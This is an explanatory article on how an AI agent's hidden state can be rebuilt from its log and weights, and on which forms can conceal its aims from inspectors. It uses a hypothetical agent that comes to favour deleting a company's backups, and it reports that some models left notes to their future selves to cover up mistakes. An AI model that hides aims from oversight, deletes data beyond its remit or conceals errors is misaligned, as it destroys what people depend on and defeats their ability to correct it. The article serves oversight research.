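# Hidden state rebuilt from the log and latent content a model generates for itself: which can conceal an AI agent's aims?

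## What does a language model carry from one step to the next?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text in small steps, and it must carry some information from each step to the next to continue the text coherently. Much of this information is text that anyone can read. The rest consists of vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody reads directly. Some of these vectors are fully determined by the text so far and the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so anyone who has both can recompute them. The model generates other vectors and then takes them back in as input, or stores them, without ever turning them into text. The difference matters most for agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. An agent that has picked up an unwanted aim could hold it in any of these forms.

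### Tokens, layers and the loop

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Each token then becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, so an input of ten tokens gives ten embeddings (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer draws in information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention, and then does further calculation on each token separately. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The number of layers varies considerably between models. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, counts 94 in Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

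The model's last layer produces a vector for the last position in the text. A final component turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, describes this as the collapse of a rich vector into one discrete token. The program adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces both a chatbot's reply and its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers.

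An agent adds an outer loop. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes the version used to train models to operate a computer. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies a task and a screenshot. The model outputs a mouse or keyboard action, the harness carries it out and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task succeeds or fails. Other agents get the output of a command or a database query instead of a screenshot. One step of the outer loop can take thousands of steps of the inner loop. The stored tokens of the whole run (instructions, tool results, written reasoning, outputs) make up its log.

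### Where a preference could sit

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud bill. The agent works for 300 steps, reading invoices and resizing servers, and at some point starts to favour deleting the company's backups. This preference is understandable given the instruction, because backups cost money every month and are needed only when something breaks. Where in the system is the preference held from one step to the next?

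It may simply be in the text. At step 40 the agent could have written that old backups are the easiest saving, and at later steps the model rereads that sentence as part of its context, the text it can currently read. Long tasks outgrow the context, so agents also keep text files, or write a summary that replaces the early part of the run. A line such as "delete snapshots first" in a notes file would still steer step 250, long after step 40 had left the context. Plain text is enough for this. According to Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models had left instructions for their future selves to cover up mistakes.

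The preference could also be stored in the key-value (KV) cache. A transformer keeps the vectors that its layers computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, describes the cache as a stack of memory blocks, each with a cell for every token. At each block, the model writes the cell for the current token and reads that cell along with all the earlier ones. In the post's example, "dog" is a sensible next word after "Fido is a" only because the model can look back at the cells for "Fido". The upper blocks hold the results of more computation than the lower ones. So when the agent reads an invoice at step 40, the cells for the line about backup storage might already encode something like "large, and safe to cut", even though the agent never writes this. Later steps could draw on it. Still,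 the program could delete the cache after every token and regenerate it by running the model over the text again, so the cache is derived state, meaning internal state that is determined by the weights and the logged tokens.

State-space models, of which Mamba is the standard example, do without a cell for each token. They fold every new token into a hidden state of fixed size. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the general rule for such updating as

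$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the newest input, $s_{t-1}$ the state before it arrived and $s_t$ the state afterwards. By step 300 the agent's leaning towards deletion would be mixed into one block of numbers along with whatever else has survived of the task. This too is derived state, since the weights and the tokens determine every update.

In Coconut, a method that Meta researchers published in 2024, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first layer as if it were a token's embedding, without choosing a token. Each vector passed back this way is called a continuous thought, and *The Weight of Silence* explains that a run of $k$ of them replaces $k$ tokens of written reasoning. The agent could weigh backups against idle servers in this form and then write only "Next: list snapshots". Models can also send each other vectors. Scribner cites a July 2026 study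 in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than text-based ones and generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens, so developers have a reason to build such agents.

A system that saves vectors for later steps or sessions has an opaque memory. The agent could store vectors on Monday and load them on Tuesday, and the preference would survive even if Tuesday's session started with an empty context.

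The model also carries its weights, which persist across every run. Training that rewarded low bills and never checked what had been lost could have put the preference in the weights before step 1. Under continual learning, where a model keeps training while in use, step 40 could even change the weights used at step 250.

The preference may also not exist in finished form in any store. Mozer and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. They point out that a model can play this game without choosing a number, by keeping each reply consistent with the earlier ones, though Gemini failed to do that here. An agent might likewise decide anew at each step to delete backups, based on the instruction and the invoice, with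 the inclination coming from its weights. Its actions could look just like those of an agent with a stored plan.

The second trial failed in the opposite way. Gemini 3 Thinking picked the number 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower". The written number had no effect on the reply. So a sentence about backups in the agent's notes is a good lead for an investigator, but its presence does not prove that it caused the deletions.

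### What an inspector may want to do

A carried aim is an objective that persists across the steps of a task and shapes later actions, wherever the system holds it. This includes a tendency that the weights recreate at every step, but not a passing remark about backups that doesn't affect later actions.

If an engineer at the company notices at step 300 that backups are disappearing, they might try to do any of four things, which people often confuse with one another.

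An engineer may want to rebuild the agent's internal state as it stood at, say, step 250. For state derived from the log, the engineer mainly needs the log and the model's weights, along with the code and settings of the original run. For a vector that never passed through text, the engineer needs either a saved copy or a way to repeat the computation that produced it. Repeating it is often possible. For example, the latent-reasoning model in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) generates its continuous thoughts without random sampling, so the same input should give the same thoughts.

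Even a perfectly rebuilt cache is an enormous table of unlabelled numbers, so researchers need separate methods to interpret it. They train probes, which are small classifiers that look for one chosen property in the vectors, or try to turn the vectors back into words. Probing can work better than reading the model's text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work by Chan and colleagues, who predicted misalignment more reliably from a model's internal activations than from its written reasoning.

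Translating vectors into words can mislead, as *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) shows with two toy languages. One language has a name for every shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A speaker wants a listener to pull the lever marked "large" when the shape is a hexagon. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but "few" is the word that makes the listener pull the right lever. An inspector who judges translations by how well they predict an agent's next action could therefore get a false account of what the agent's vectors represent. Andreas and colleagues chose accuracy about the world as their standard, and proved that in simplified games this reduces the players' reward by only a bounded amount.

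Logged text can also be hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that the models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then give a perfectly coherent answer. Even readable English may mislead. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, describes groups of ten agents that had to name objects with no distinguishing features. Some of them settled on words like "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour, so someone could read the full logs without learning what "red" referred to. Late in a follow-up experiment, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups.

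The engineer may also want to know where the aim came from, because the remedy depends on the source. The aim could have come from the company's instruction, from a web page on saving money that the agent read at step 38, or from training. A probe that detects "delete backups" in the cache at step 250 does not show which of these it was.

Finally, the engineer may want to remove the aim, and deleting the offending line from the notes file is not enough. If the agent keeps running on its existing cache, the vectors for later tokens still reflect the deleted line, because the model computed them while that line was in the context. Any text the agent wrote because of the line also stays in the context. Restarting with an empty context and no saved memory would clear all of this without anyone reading the vectors, but if the aim came from the weights, it may well be back by step 40 of the next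 run.

### "Hidden state" and "neuralese"

"Hidden state" and "recurrence" each have several meanings, which confuses discussion of these questions. Quanta Magazine uses "hidden state" for the last embedding at the top of a transformer, just before it is turned into a word. Raschka uses it for the summary that a recurrent neural network, an older design, carries from one token to the next, and also for the intermediate vectors passed between a transformer's layers. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, the final hidden state is fed back as the next input and serves as a continuous thought. A reader who knows only that a model "has a hidden state" therefore can't tell whether that state can be recovered from the log alone. Mozer and colleagues make a similar complaint about "recurrence", whose varieties they call "easily conflated".

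The meaning of "neuralese" has shifted further. Andreas and colleagues tentatively proposed the word in 2017 for the vectors that jointly trained agents send one another. In one of their games, two cars that cannot see each other exchange such vectors to cross an intersection without colliding. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, applied the word to a process within a single model. Baronchelli recounts that its phrase "neuralese recurrence and memory" refers to a way of extending a model's reasoning without leaving a written trace. Some writers use "neuralese" even more broadly, to mean the internal activations of any neural network.

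*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* proposes a taxonomy to address confusion among safety researchers, some of whom pictured indefinitely long chains of vectors while others pictured an alien language written in tokens. It reserves "neuralese" for reasoning of arbitrary depth in vectors, which a model achieves by feeding its results back in, and recommends no longer using the term for text that has drifted away from ordinary language. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* calls the drifted text "Thinkish".

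*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts the taxonomy's meaning of neuralese and sets a threshold of more than 10,000 heavy operations in sequence, such as matrix multiplications, with no readable text in between. By the post's count, a forward pass of Qwen3-235B takes 470. A model of that depth could bypass text by feeding back about twenty continuous thoughts in a row without counting as neuralese. In the comments, one reader calls continual learning analogous to neuralese because changed weights also carry information forward in a form nobody can read. Another doubts that the similarity is worrying, since such a model would still have to write out any long chain of reasoning.

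The loose use of "neuralese" began to matter in public in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra was a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. *What is neuralese?*, a post from the following day, called this "a neuralese recurrent loop". Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI rejected the label. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. In the looped designs that Raschka describes, each extra pass writes its keys and values into a cache, just as extra layers would, and a rerun over the text would regenerate them. "Neuralese" was first a name for messages between agents,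 but people were now applying it to derived state.

Microsoft uses the term "neuralese" most broadly. Its December 2026 safety report warns of neuralese, by which it means, according to Baronchelli, AI reasoning or communication that humans cannot see or cannot understand. The company's draft code of conduct forbids its models to use it. Taken literally, that definition would cover much of the activity in any ordinary chatbot's key-value cache, which nobody reads, so Microsoft presumably means something narrower.

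## Why can a cached or state-space hidden state be rebuilt from the log?

An engineer can rebuild both a key-value cache and a state-space hidden state from the log because the model computes each new state from the previous state and the newest token, using fixed weights. A short proof makes this argument precise and shows which conditions it needs.

### The argument by induction

Mozer and colleagues give a general update rule, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. We assume that nobody changes the weights or the code during the run, so $f$ stays the same. We also assume that the engineer knows the starting state $s_0$, usually an empty cache or a block of zeros, and that the log contains every input $x_1, \dots, x_t$ in order.

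The state after one token is $s_1 = f(s_0, x_1)$. Since $f$ and $s_0$ are constants, $s_1$ depends only on $x_1$. Now suppose that the state after $t-1$ tokens depends only on those tokens, so that $s_{t-1} = F_{t-1}(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for some function $F_{t-1}$. Substituting this into the rule gives

$$s_t = f\big(F_{t-1}(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),\, x_t\big) = F_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

So if the claim holds after one token, it holds after two, then three, and so on to the end of the run. The proof also shows how to rebuild the state. To get the cloud-bill agent's state at step 250, the engineer starts from $s_0$ and feeds in the logged tokens up to that step.

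Each assumption can fail. If a model keeps training while in use, $f$ changes. If a session begins by loading saved vectors, the log doesn't specify $s_0$. And continuous thoughts are inputs that the log doesn't contain, so the proof as it stands doesn't cover them.

Random sampling doesn't prevent the rebuild either. Suppose the model gives "snapshots" a probability of 60% and "instances" 40%, and the program draws "instances". The program picks this token using a random number $u_t$, so $x_{t+1} = g(s_t, u_t)$. The random number can affect the next state $s_{t+1}$ only through $x_{t+1}$, which is in the log. During replay, the engineer skips the draw and feeds in the logged token.

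An engineer who has the log therefore doesn't need the random seed, though someone regenerating the same text from the prompt alone would need it. This assumes that randomness enters only when a token is sampled. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note that in current models with a written chain of thought, each forward pass ends with a sampling step. If a model added random noise to its vectors between layers, the engineer would also need the noise or its seed.

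### What goes into the key-value cache

A transformer's cache fits the rule above, with $f$ meaning "compute the cells for the new token and append them". To see that these cells depend on nothing except tokens and weights, it helps to follow one token up through the layers. The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the calculation for the common modern design:

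1. The program looks up the token's embedding, which becomes the residual vector $h$ at the bottom of the stack.
2. The layer rescales $h$ to a standard size, giving $\bar h$, and multiplies it by two fixed matrices. One product is the value, $V = \bar h W_V$. The other, rotated by an angle that depends on the token's position $p$, is the key, $K = R_p \bar h W_K$. Both go into the cache.
3. A third matrix produces a query. The layer compares the query with the keys of this token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. After one more matrix multiplication, it adds the result to $h$.
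4. A small feed-forward network, which works on this token alone, adds its own result to $h$. The new $h$ enters the next layer, and the calculation repeats from step 2.

A second induction, over layers, completes the argument. The embeddings entering the first layer depend only on the tokens. If the residual vectors entering a layer depend only on the tokens up to that point, so do the keys and values it computes and the vectors it passes to the next layer. So if the cells for an invoice line encode something like "large, and safe to cut", that content comes from the invoice, the text before it and the weights.

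In these models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so a later token never changes an earlier cell of the cache. The cache at step 250 is therefore the first part of the cache at step 300, unless the program shortened the context in between.

### Testing this on real models

Qasim and colleagues tested the claim on six small open models from four families, with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. In their most-quoted experiment, they ran a 24-token text through each model and saved both the cache and the residual vector entering each layer. They then applied each layer's rescaling, matrices and rotation to its saved vector to recompute the keys and values. In every layer with ordinary attention, the results matched the cached keys and values bit for bit.

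This result is not very surprising, because both calculations apply the same operations to the same vector. It confirms that the cache holds no information beyond what is in the residual stream. But the experiment doesn't start from the log, since the saved vectors came from the original run.

Another of their experiments is closer to what an inspector would do. Each of the six models answered the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms" twice, always choosing the most probable next token. One run used the cache, and the other kept no cache and reran the whole text for every new token. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways, and the cacheless runs took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. Thirty tokens on one prompt is a small test, though, and two slightly different caches could lead to the same token.

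The paper's memory figures need some care. Gemma 3-4B, the largest model they tested, has 34 layers, each with 4 parallel sets of keys and values of 256 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. The cache for one token therefore takes

$$2 \times 34 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes} \approx 136 \text{ KB}$$

where the leading 2 counts keys and values separately. A residual vector has 2,560 numbers and takes 5 KB. Qasim and colleagues propose to save one such vector per token in place of the 136 KB, and to recompute the keys and values when the model needs them.

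A token has a different residual vector at every layer, and the bit-for-bit comparison used all of them, so one multiplication per layer cannot turn a single 5 KB vector into the whole cache. *AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that saving all 34 vectors would take 170 KB, more than the cache itself. A program that saves only one vector per token has to run the layers again to get the others. To recover every layer, it must save the vector that enters the lowest one, which is the token's embedding. Anyone with the weights can look up the embedding from the token's four-byte number in the vocabulary, so an inspector who also has the log does not need the 5 KB vector.

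The follow-up also tests this better. Li and colleagues saved the residual vectors at a few chosen layers, deleted the cache, reran the layers in between and compared every key and value with the original. They tested twelve models from six families, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on three types of processor. At the widest spacing they kept only the vectors entering the lowest layer, so the rebuild was effectively a replay from the tokens. The keys and values matched exactly, as long as the rerun used the same numerical precision, software routines and grouping of tokens as the original.

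Gemma was an exception in the earlier paper. In 29 of its 34 layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, and the cached keys carry a rotation that depends on position within the window. Qasim and colleagues recovered the values in these layers exactly but got the keys wrong. When they ran Gemma by this method on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, its score fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. Li and colleagues fixed this by saving a position number with each token, which takes four bytes per token, and the keys then matched in every layer. The shortcut had dropped the position, but an inspector with a complete log can recover it by counting the tokens.

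### Mamba and a small worked example

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe attention as a method that doesn't compress its context at all, because the cache keeps something for every token. Their alternative squeezes the context into a hidden state $h_t$ of fixed size:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $\bar{B}_t$ sets how strongly the new input enters, and $C_t$ determines what the layer reads out of the state as $y_t$. Earlier state-space models used the same three settings at every token. Gu and Dao let them depend on the current input, so the state can retain a relevant word and leave out filler. The induction still works because the right-hand side depends only on the old state and the new input. In the upper layers, $x_t$ is a vector from the layer below rather than a token, and the layer-by-layer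 argument used for the cache applies here too.

A version with single numbers shows how this behaves. Let $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ and start from zero.

| Step | Input, run A | State, run A | Input, run B | State, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Anyone who has the log of run A's inputs can use $h_3 = 0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$ to work out that its state is 8. But someone who finds only the 8 can't tell which run it came from, because many different inputs give the same total.

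The two runs already have the same state at step 2. From then on, a model with this state would treat them identically, whatever it read next, because only the log records the difference between "4, 2" and "0, 4". An engineer who wants to know where an aim came from therefore needs the log, even with a perfect copy of the state.

### Why replay can run in parallel

The recipe from the induction goes through the log one token at a time, which would be slow for a long run. Mamba's update allows a faster method because it is linear in the old state: each step multiplies the state by something and then adds something. Two such steps in a row are equivalent to a single step of the same kind. If one step turns $h$ into $ah + b$ and the next uses $a'$ and $b'$, then together they give

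$$a'(ah + b) + b' = (a'a)\,h + (a'b + b')$$

*Arcee* (2025), a paper on Mamba for image generation, describes this pairing rule as the basis of Mamba's fast implementation. In run A, step 2 multiplies the state by 0.5 and adds 2, and step 3 multiplies it by 0.5 and adds 6. Together, they multiply the state by 0.25 and add $0.5 \times 2 + 6 = 7$. The state after step 1 was 4, so the state after step 3 is $0.25 \times 4 + 7 = 8$, as before.

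A computer can combine steps this way before it has computed the state after step 1. It can combine all the steps in a log in pairs at the same time, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 1,024 steps take ten rounds. This works because $\bar{A}_t$ and $\bar{B}_t$ depend on the input and not on the previous state. If the rule were instead $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, the induction would still hold, but there would be no short formula for two steps in a row, and the replay would have to compute the steps in order.

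### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi K3

Newer models use a more elaborate state. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention, the state is a matrix $S$ that works as a lookup table. The layer stores a value $v$ under a key $k$ by adding $vk^\top$ to $S$, and retrieves it by multiplying $S$ by $k$. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) explains that once a text has more tokens than the matrix has dimensions, the entries inevitably begin to interfere.

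Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, deals with this by shrinking the whole table a little at each step, $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, with $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. It can't forget one entry without fading all the others equally. Gated DeltaNet, the design that Yang and colleagues introduced, also corrects individual entries. It first fades the table to $\hat S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}$, then looks up what the faded table holds under the new key and moves that part of the way towards the new value, with $\beta_t$ setting how far:

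$$S_t = \hat S_t + \beta_t\left(v_t - \hat S_t k_t\right)k_t^\top$$

Suppose the table holds the number 10 under a key of length one, and the new value for that key is 4. With $\alpha_t$ close to 1 and $\beta_t = 0.5$, Gated DeltaNet moves the stored number halfway to the new one, to about 7, and barely changes entries under unrelated keys. Mamba-2 with the same $\alpha_t$ would add the new value to the old and store about 14.

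Yang and colleagues point out that this correction is the same as one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, with the state in place of the weights. In that sense the layer learns as it reads. This doesn't break the induction the way continual learning would, because the layer computes the keys, values, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current input with fixed weights. Replaying the log therefore repeats the learning exactly.

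The update is also still linear in $S$, so steps still combine. But the old state is now multiplied by a full matrix instead of a single number, and multiplying thousands of matrices together takes a lot of computation. Programs therefore split the text into chunks. Inside a chunk they use a compact formula for the product of all the matrices, and between chunks they pass on only the state. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) gives the number of sequential steps as the length of the text divided by the length of a chunk, so a log of 100,000 tokens in chunks of 100 would need 1,000 steps. *FlashQLA* (2026), a paper on faster code for Gated DeltaNet, explains that each chunk needs the state from the end of the chunk before it.

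Some current models, such as Qwen3.5, use Gated DeltaNet. Kimi K3, the open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released in July 2026, uses a descendant called Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this descendant and describes it as Gated DeltaNet with finer-grained gating. Each dimension of the key has its own decay rate, instead of one rate $\alpha_t$ for the whole table, so some dimensions can fade quickly while others persist. If all the rates are equal, the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

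K3 has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers that attend over the full text, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The Kimi Delta Attention layers keep fixed-size tables, and the others keep a cache that grows with the text. Replaying the log once rebuilds both, because the induction over layers doesn't require every layer to be of the same type.

Mixed designs like this one exist partly because a fixed-size state loses information. Yang and colleagues hid a number in a long text and asked models with 1.3 billion parameters to retrieve it. With 1,000 tokens of text, Mamba-2 succeeded 99.4% of the time and Gated DeltaNet 100%. With 8,000 tokens, their success rates fell to 17.0% and 29.6%. The number was still in the log, where a person could have found it with a text search.

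### What a replay costs

Replaying a run is usually much faster than the original run, even though the amount of arithmetic is similar. During generation, the model can't start on a token until the program has chosen the one before it. During replay, all the tokens are already known, so each layer can process long stretches of text at once. Engineers call the first case decode and the second prefill, and write separate code for each. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) explains that in Gated DeltaNet, decode starts from an existing state and adds a few updates, while prefill takes a whole sequence and returns the outputs and the final state. Replay also skips the last stage of the model, because tokens already in the log don't need new probabilities.

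Rebuild time also depends on how the work is organised. Li and colleagues rebuilt the cache of a 24-layer model for a 512-token text in two ways. Starting again from the bottom layer to rebuild each layer's cache meant running 276 layers and took 522 milliseconds. They needed to run only 23 layers when they went through the model once and saved the keys and values along the way, which took about a tenth of the time.

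Kimi's prices for K3 give a rough idea of the cost at full scale: $15 per million tokens written, $3 per million new tokens read, and $0.30 per million tokens reread from the cache. Suppose the cloud-bill agent ran on K3 for 300 steps and left a log of a million tokens, made up of 200,000 that it wrote and 800,000 that it read as tool results. The writing would have cost $3 and the new reading $2.40. Each step also resends the log so far, which averages half a million tokens, and this adds about $45 at the cached price. One pass over the finished log would cost $3. However, an ordinary paid request doesn't return the model's internal vectors, so the engineer would need to run the published weights on their own machines.

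Replaying a transformer's log up to one step also gives the cache for every earlier step, because new tokens don't overwrite earlier entries. But the program overwrites a recurrent state with each new token, as SemiAnalysis explains in *Recurrent state*, so an engineer who wants to see it at steps 100 and 250 must save copies along the way. Keeping a copy for every token would take up the memory that the design was meant to save. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that vLLM, a program for running models, saves K3's recurrent states every 32,000 tokens and at the ends of prompts. An inspector who kept similar snapshots, along with the attention cache, would have to replay at most 32,000 tokens to reach any point.

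### Nothing secret, but not readable either

Information theory has a measure for how much remains unknown about one thing when another is known, called conditional entropy. For a state $S$, given the logged tokens $X$ and the weights $W$, it is

$$H(S \mid X, W) = -\sum_{x,w,s} p(x,w,s)\,\log_2 p(s \mid x, w)$$

By the induction, each combination of log and weights allows only one state. That state has probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the sum is zero. Qasim and colleagues state a narrower version, that the cache has zero conditional entropy given the residual stream. The tokens and weights determine the residual stream, so the cache also has zero conditional entropy given the log and weights.

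The entropy of the log given the hidden state needn't be zero. If runs A and B from the table were equally likely and the only possibilities, finding an 8 would leave one bit of uncertainty about which one happened.

This limits what an agent can hide in derived state. It can't make a random choice and store the result only in its cache, because every random choice has to pass through a token. In the guessing game that Mozer and colleagues played with Gemini, the model might have settled on a number internally without writing it down. If so, replaying the same conversation would reproduce that number. The engineer can also edit the log before replaying it. For example, they could delete the web page that the agent read at step 38, replay the rest and compare the state at step 250 with the original, although the later tokens would still show the page's influence on what the agent wrote.

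But zero conditional entropy means only that someone could work the state out, not that anyone can understand it. The rules of chess and the position on the board determine whether White can force a win, so that answer also has zero conditional entropy, but most people couldn't tell by looking at the board.

The entropy is zero given the weights, but the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read either. If training has left a model with a dislike of backups, the calculation treats that dislike as known because it is stored in the weights, so the entropy is zero for this model just as it is for a harmless one. Someone who has the log but not the weights may be unable to rebuild the hidden state, because different models could have produced the same text with different internal states.

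Replaying the log also gives the inspector much more material to examine. By Li and colleagues' figures, the cache of Llama-3.1-8B takes 128 KB per token, so a log of 100,000 tokens, stored as 400 KB of token numbers, becomes about 13 GB of cache, or 6.5 billion unlabeled numbers. Simplifying them can be risky. Qasim and colleagues kept only the 32 strongest of 64 directions in the matrices that produce a small model's keys and values. By a standard measure, this preserved more than 95% of the matrices' content, but only 15% of the model's output tokens still matched. This cut was crude, but it shows that the small part removed can matter a great deal to what the model does.

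For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues count written tokens as readable points in a model's computation and hidden states as opaque, even in an ordinary transformer that anyone with the weights could rerun.

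## What can make the rebuilt state differ from the original?

The proof that the log determines the hidden state treats the model as an exact mathematical function, which real computers only approximate. An exact replay needs the weights, the complete log, the same arithmetic in the same order, and the same rules about what stays in the cache. It fails if anyone changed the hidden-state vectors directly during the run. Rounding affects almost every replay but does little to hide an aim. Missing inputs and altered caches matter more to someone looking for a hidden aim.

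### Rounding and batch size

Models usually run on numbers with few significant digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three decimal digits, and FP32, which takes twice the memory, keeps about seven. With so few digits, the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a format keeps three digits and a program adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010.

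Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that chatbots give varying answers even without random sampling because the size of the batch, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together, varies. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the last digits of one customer's results depend on how busy the server is. A popular explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers in whatever order its parallel cores finish. The paper shows that this is mostly wrong, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical results.

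The researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time and always choosing the most probable next token. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

They fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The attention kernel, for example, splits the cached tokens into pieces of a fixed size, instead of into a number of pieces that depends on the load. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the server was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a test job on a smaller model.

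Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to reduce this slowdown. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both adopted batch-invariant kernels, but a single request that needs them forces the whole batch onto the slower code, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the ordinary kernels and pads batches to the same shape, because most kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the result can also change with how the server divides up a prompt and when it discards and recomputes parts of the cache.

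Different hardware can also make the rebuilt state differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of GPUs can significantly change a model's responses, especially for reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

In mixture-of-experts models, a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and this choice may differ when the state is rebuilt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that experts can have limited capacity, so the choice of expert for one token can depend on other requests in the batch. Rounding could also change the router's choice when experts' scores are close. The token would then pass through different weights, which could change its vectors far more than a rounding error in the last digit.

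### How far apart are the two caches?

Replaying a log quickly by processing many tokens at once changes the order in which numbers are added. Qasim and colleagues saw no effect on the output when they compared cached and cacheless runs over 30 tokens. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) made a similar comparison over 128 tokens of answers to maths problems, using three models in a 16-bit format. The two methods produced different text in every case, even without random sampling. In a 32-bit format (FP32), the text no longer differed.

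*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) tested replay more directly, on 200 difficult science questions. The 14-billion-parameter model writes three separate attempts at a question, merges them and answers. Lorup stopped it just before the merge and built the cache from the same tokens in two ways, one token at a time (as in the original run) and all at once. The model then continued from each cache, always taking the most probable token.

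| | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference between the two caches | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
| Different continuations | 166 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Different final answers | 49 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Answers that changed between right and wrong | 20 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

In BF16, the model was about equally accurate with both caches, with 93 and 95 correct answers, but the fast replay led to different text, typically starting about 88 tokens after the restart. When Lorup swapped the caches in cases where the texts differed, the continuation followed the cache in all 24 cases, and in all 43 with a later version of the model.

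In another 12 tests, Lorup compared the cache from a live run with one rebuilt a token at a time on the same machine, and the two matched bit for bit. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a rerun is exact if it groups the tokens as the original run did. An engineer can therefore get an exact copy in at least some setups, but rebuilding a token at a time is slower than parallel replay.

Recurrent states can match exactly too. *FrontierReplay* (2026) saved the inputs to a model's recurrent layers, later reran only the state updates, and got states identical to those from an uninterrupted pass over the text. This test also started from saved vectors rather than from the tokens alone.

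### Why the logged tokens keep the replay on track

Feeding in the logged tokens makes the random seed unnecessary and also limits the effect of rounding errors. If an error makes the model pick a different token during a rerun, the engineer still feeds in the logged one. The cached numbers differ slightly from the originals, but both runs process the same tokens.

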